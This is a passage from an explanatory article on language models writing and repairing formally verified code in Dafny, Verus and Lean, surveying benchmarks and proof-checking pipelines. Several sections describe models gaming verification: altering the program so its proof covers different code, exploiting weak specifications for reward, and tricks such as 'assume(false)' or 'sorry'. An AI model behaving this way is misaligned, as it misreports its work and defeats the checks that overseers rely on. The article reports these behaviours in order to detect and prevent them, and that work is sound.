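The second postcondition rules out undercharging and the third rules out overcharging, so together they leave exactly one fee for each weight.

Dafny can't run the loop for every weight. Instead it relies on loop invariants, which are conditions that hold when the loop begins and after every pass. Let I be the invariants, B the loop condition, S the loop body and R the postconditions. Dafny has to prove three things, which it translates into formulas for an automated solver called Z3:

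- I holds when the loop begins.
- If I and B hold and S runs once, I still holds.
- If I holds and B does not, R holds.

The first two proofs succeed here, but the third fails. When the loop ends, we know only that the weight g is less than covered + 1000, but the second postcondition requires g to be at most covered. Dafny reports that it could not prove this postcondition and points to its line. Since that line rules out undercharging, the message suggests the loop stops too early. Changing the loop condition to `covered < g` fixes this, and the proof then holds for every positive weight. The round patch would fail the same check, because at 2,200 grams it charges 5, which covers only 2,000.

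### What a failed proof tells the model

A test failure such as "fee(2.5): expected 6, got 5" gives a concrete wrong output. A failed proof shows only that the verifier did not find a proof. For example, without the invariant that links `covered` to the fee, Dafny rejects even the corrected loop, which computes every fee correctly. Dafny can sometimes supply a counterexample, but when an invariant is missing, the counterexample may describe a state that the program never reaches.

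Correct code fails in this way very often. In *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs*, Wu, Mendes and Abreu (2025) ran Dafny on the 782 programs in the DafnyBench collection. With their invariants and other hints, 776 programs verified, but only 230 did after the benchmark's builders had removed the hints. Some of that drop occurred because the removal left 70 programs that no longer compiled, according to Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) in *DafnyPro*.

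Even with good invariants, a program may not verify without extra helper lines. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a program that counts occurrences in an array `a` and verifies only after someone adds `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length]`. This line states that the whole array equals the slice from its start to its end. That is obvious to a person, but Dafny did not use the fact until it was written out. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026), 56% of 110 programs needed such helpers. In the study's statistical model, each extra helper line cut a language model's odds of success by about 44%, while each extra line of ordinary code cut them by 7%.

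The same study offers something rare in this field, a comparison of verifier feedback with independent attempts. The models received working code and had to add the specification and everything the proof needed. Both methods had five attempts:

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with verifier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 43.6% | 75.5% |
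| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4 | 29.1% | 30.9% |

These gaps are far larger than most in the experiments with test feedback. Part of the reason may be that the repair prompt also contained a catalogue of common proof fixes, which the independent attempts lacked. Repair calls to Claude Opus 4.5 cost about twice as much, but independent attempts had improved only from 46.4% after the first to 51.8% after the fifth, so a few more would hardly have closed the gap. It also makes sense that the messages help here, because the helpers Dafny will need are hard to predict. However, the models were repairing proofs of code that was already correct.

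### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus (a verifier for Rust code) and 7,141 for Lean. They kept 10,868 after removing those that failed to compile or had other defects.

Each task is a file with tagged sections. The model sees the specification but returns text only for the empty sections, which are for the code, the proof and any helper definitions. An ordinary program inserts this text into the original file, so the model cannot edit the specification. The program also rejects known tricks, such as `assume(false)` in Dafny, which makes anything provable, and `sorry` in Lean, which stands for a missing proof. If this check or the verifier finds a problem, the errors go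 back to the model. The model has five attempts at each task, or ten on a difficult set about arithmetic with very large numbers.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,161 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline rates of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so no single model reached them. The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications.

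The three languages had different mixes of tasks, which could explain some of the differences. *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms, avoids this problem by giving each algorithm the same specification in all three languages. The languages ranked in the same order, with success rates of 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to a solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. Verus proofs also have to account for details such as integer overflow, which Dafny's unbounded integers avoid.

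### The newest results

Those rates are now badly out of date. *VeriContest* (2026) is a benchmark of about 1,000 programming-contest problems in Rust. In one of its tasks, the model receives correct code and its specification and must write the Verus proof. In May 2026, the best model succeeded on its first attempt for 13.82% of problems.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from their company, Asymptotic, that translates Rust code and its specifications into Lean. The tool turned VeriContest's 1,007 problems into 1,325 theorems, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The pipeline accepted a proof only if the code and the theorem were byte-for-byte unchanged and Lean reported no assumptions beyond its three standard ones.

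The agents had up to 40 official checks and could run Lean freely in between, so their results are not comparable with those from a single attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The model may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems. Other current models did about as well on a sample of ten theorems. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every level of reasoning effort, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

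Every program was correct to begin with, so this is still not evidence of code repair. But with a better prover, a failed proof is stronger evidence that the code is wrong. Suppose half of 100 patches are correct. A prover that succeeds on 30% of correct code, roughly Dafny's rate without hints, leaves 85 patches unproved, of which 35 are correct. A prover that succeeds on 98% leaves 51 unproved, of which only one is correct. With the second prover, a repair loop can treat a failed proof much like a failed test.

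### Repairing arithmetic faults

Wu, Mendes and Abreu took verified Dafny programs and introduced one arithmetic error into each, for example by swapping + and − or changing a constant. This gave them 3,104 faulty programs with correct specifications to start from.

Their tool looks for the fault without running the program. It works out what must be true after each statement and has Dafny check whether this implies the postconditions. In one example, a function for the absolute value of x should return −x when x is negative but returns x × 1. On that branch, x < 0 and the result equals x × 1. These facts do not imply that the result equals −x, so the tool marks the line. It then has a language model rewrite the line, up to three times, and Dafny checks each version. Llama 3 proposed `return -x;`, which Dafny verified.

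The tool marked the faulty line in 89.7% of programs. This rate is high partly because the tool marked so many lines, on average about half in the simpler set of programs and about 70% in the larger set. Marking 70% of the lines at random would catch about 70% of the faults.

GPT-4o mini, the best of the four models, repaired 74.18% of the programs. In the larger set, 66% of repairs succeeded on the first attempt, and later attempts often produced the same wrong line. The tool's prompt contains the marked program but no description of the failed proof, so the verifier was mainly used to choose the line to repair and filter the model's answers. Wu, Mendes and Abreu limited the problem to one-line arithmetic errors. Most of the faulty programs still had the invariants of the correct version, which can reveal the fix. In `Fee`, for example, the third invariant nearly states the correct loop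 condition.

### Checking that the model changed only what it may

A model asked to write only the proof can cheat by changing the program, so that the proof is about a different program. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a loop should start with `b := a + 1`, but the model returned the program with `b := a`. This change makes the model's invariant, `a <= b <= n`, true at the start even if `a` equals `n`.

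*DafnyPro* prevents this by using Dafny's parser to strip the invariants, assertions and other annotations from the model's answer and requiring the remaining code to be identical to the original. Two other components help the model find a proof. One removes invariants that the verifier can't prove and tries again. The other supplies eight general proof hints, such as the one about array slices.

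With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full system verified 86.18% of DafnyBench, about 16 points more than a loop with verifier feedback alone. The hints added 9.97 points, and removing invariants added 3.19. Another 3.58 points came from using the parser to fix the 70 benchmark programs that did not compile, though Banerjee and colleagues credit this gain to the check for changes to the code. They did not measure how often that check caught a model changing the code, and a check that rejects false successes should lower a score.

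In bug repair, by contrast, the specification must stay fixed while the code can change. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) requires the model's answer to include all the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses. As described, this rule would still allow a model to add `requires g <= 2000` to `Fee`, and the faulty loop would then verify because it is correct for light parcels. A model could also keep a clause but redefine a term that the clause uses. *AxDafny* uses a second language model to look for such changes, but it is safer to compare the whole specification with the original, as the vericoding benchmark's template in effect does.

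### What a proof leaves open

Without its second postcondition, `Fee` could return 5 for every parcel and still verify. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small Qwen model on Dafny tasks with a reward for programs that verified, and the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Some of this success came from the model learning to exploit similar gaps in specifications. One task required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. Tan then filtered the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithful, nontrivial specifications, which left 1,149.

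A specification can be missing altogether. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Python programs by way of Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so verification did not show that their output was correct. The model was following the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either. Most of the programs were still right, since 92.6% passed the benchmark's basic tests.

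Several other studies have measured how often formal specifications are weak or wrong:

- Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of solved tasks in their own benchmark. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from the original source.
- Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 tasks. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.
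- In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 169 of 188 model-written specifications were correct or defensible. Random testing exposed errors in two that a model acting as judge had approved.
- Faria and colleagues judged 96.4% of model-written specifications equivalent to an expert's.

The last two rates are encouraging, but a bug-repair loop starts from faulty code, which seems to make writing a correct specification much harder. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for C programs from both the requirement and a faulty implementation. A faithful specification should make the faulty program fail verification. For every model, including GPT-5.5, only about a quarter of the specifications were right. If possible, a team should therefore write and freeze the specification before the model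 sees the code.

The specification can also be tested by checking which outputs it accepts. For a parcel of 2,500 grams, the postconditions should accept a fee of 6 and reject 5 and 7. Without the third postcondition, they would also accept 7, which would reveal the gap. Vempaty and colleagues applied a check of this kind to 1,316 Rust solutions that had a proof and passed hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) also had a specification that passed the check.

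Preconditions need testing too. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java method that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. The method verified against a model's specification, but the precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+", so the proof did not cover them.

A proof also depends on whatever the verifier accepts without proof. In Dafny, this includes statements marked `assume` or `{:axiom}` and outside code marked `{:extern}`, and *AxDafny* searches for these by name. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, which is harder to evade than a search by name. If a tool translates the program before verifying it, as Asymptotic's does, the translation must also be correct.

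Even with a good specification, a proof covers only the properties the specification states. Of 127 programs that *AxDafny* verified on easy and medium contest problems, 38 passed the original tests. None of the other 89 gave a wrong answer, but they ran out of time or memory, which their specifications did not limit.

Writing proofs used to be a large part of the cost of verification. Tan cites published projects with three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. If a proof now costs about a dollar, the specification becomes the main expense. The best model in *VeriContest* wrote correct code for 97.51% of problems but a correct specification for only 57.16%. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

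### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Equivalence checking avoids this expense by using an existing program as the specification. A solver searches for a permitted input x on which programs P and Q differ:

`there is an x in D such that P(x) ≠ Q(x)`

If the solver proves that no such x exists, the programs are equivalent. If it finds one, the developer gets a counterexample, as with a failed test.

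Compiler developers use this idea in translation validation. A compiler turns source code into machine code and rearranges it to run faster. Proving that a compiler never makes a mistake takes a lot of work, so a separate checker examines each translation and tries to prove that the output behaves like the source. The compiler can make mistakes, as a language model can, but a sound checker will not accept a wrong translation.

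The method works best on short code without loops, or when both versions have loops of the same shape, which the checker can compare pass by pass. For parcels above 2 kg, a solver can easily show that `5 + (g - 2000 + 999) / 1000` and `5 + (g - 1001) / 1000` give the same fee under whole-number division. Showing that either formula matches the loop in `Fee` requires a loop invariant. The proof becomes much harder when the programs use different algorithms or depend on outside services. Some checkers follow each loop for only a fixed number of passes, so their proofs don't cover longer runs.

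Serbanuta and colleagues had a strong prover but used equivalence proofs selectively. To get one problem into Lean, they replaced a function that rotates a queue with one that only counts, and proved the two equivalent by induction. For the translated programs, they relied on sampled comparison and found no differences in 19,555 test cases from 105 problems.

Refactoring and translation suit equivalence checking because the new program should behave exactly like the old one, so no one has to write a separate specification. The old program's bugs count as correct behaviour, which is acceptable when the aim is only to move the code to another language.

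Bug repair is different because the repaired program must not be equivalent to the faulty one. A team can still try to prove strict preservation, meaning equivalence only on inputs the old code handled correctly, but someone has to specify those inputs. For the carrier, they are weights up to 2 kg and whole kilograms above that. Such a proof would rule out the flat fee of 6 but not the round patch. Excluding that patch requires a specification of the fees for fractional weights above 2 kg.
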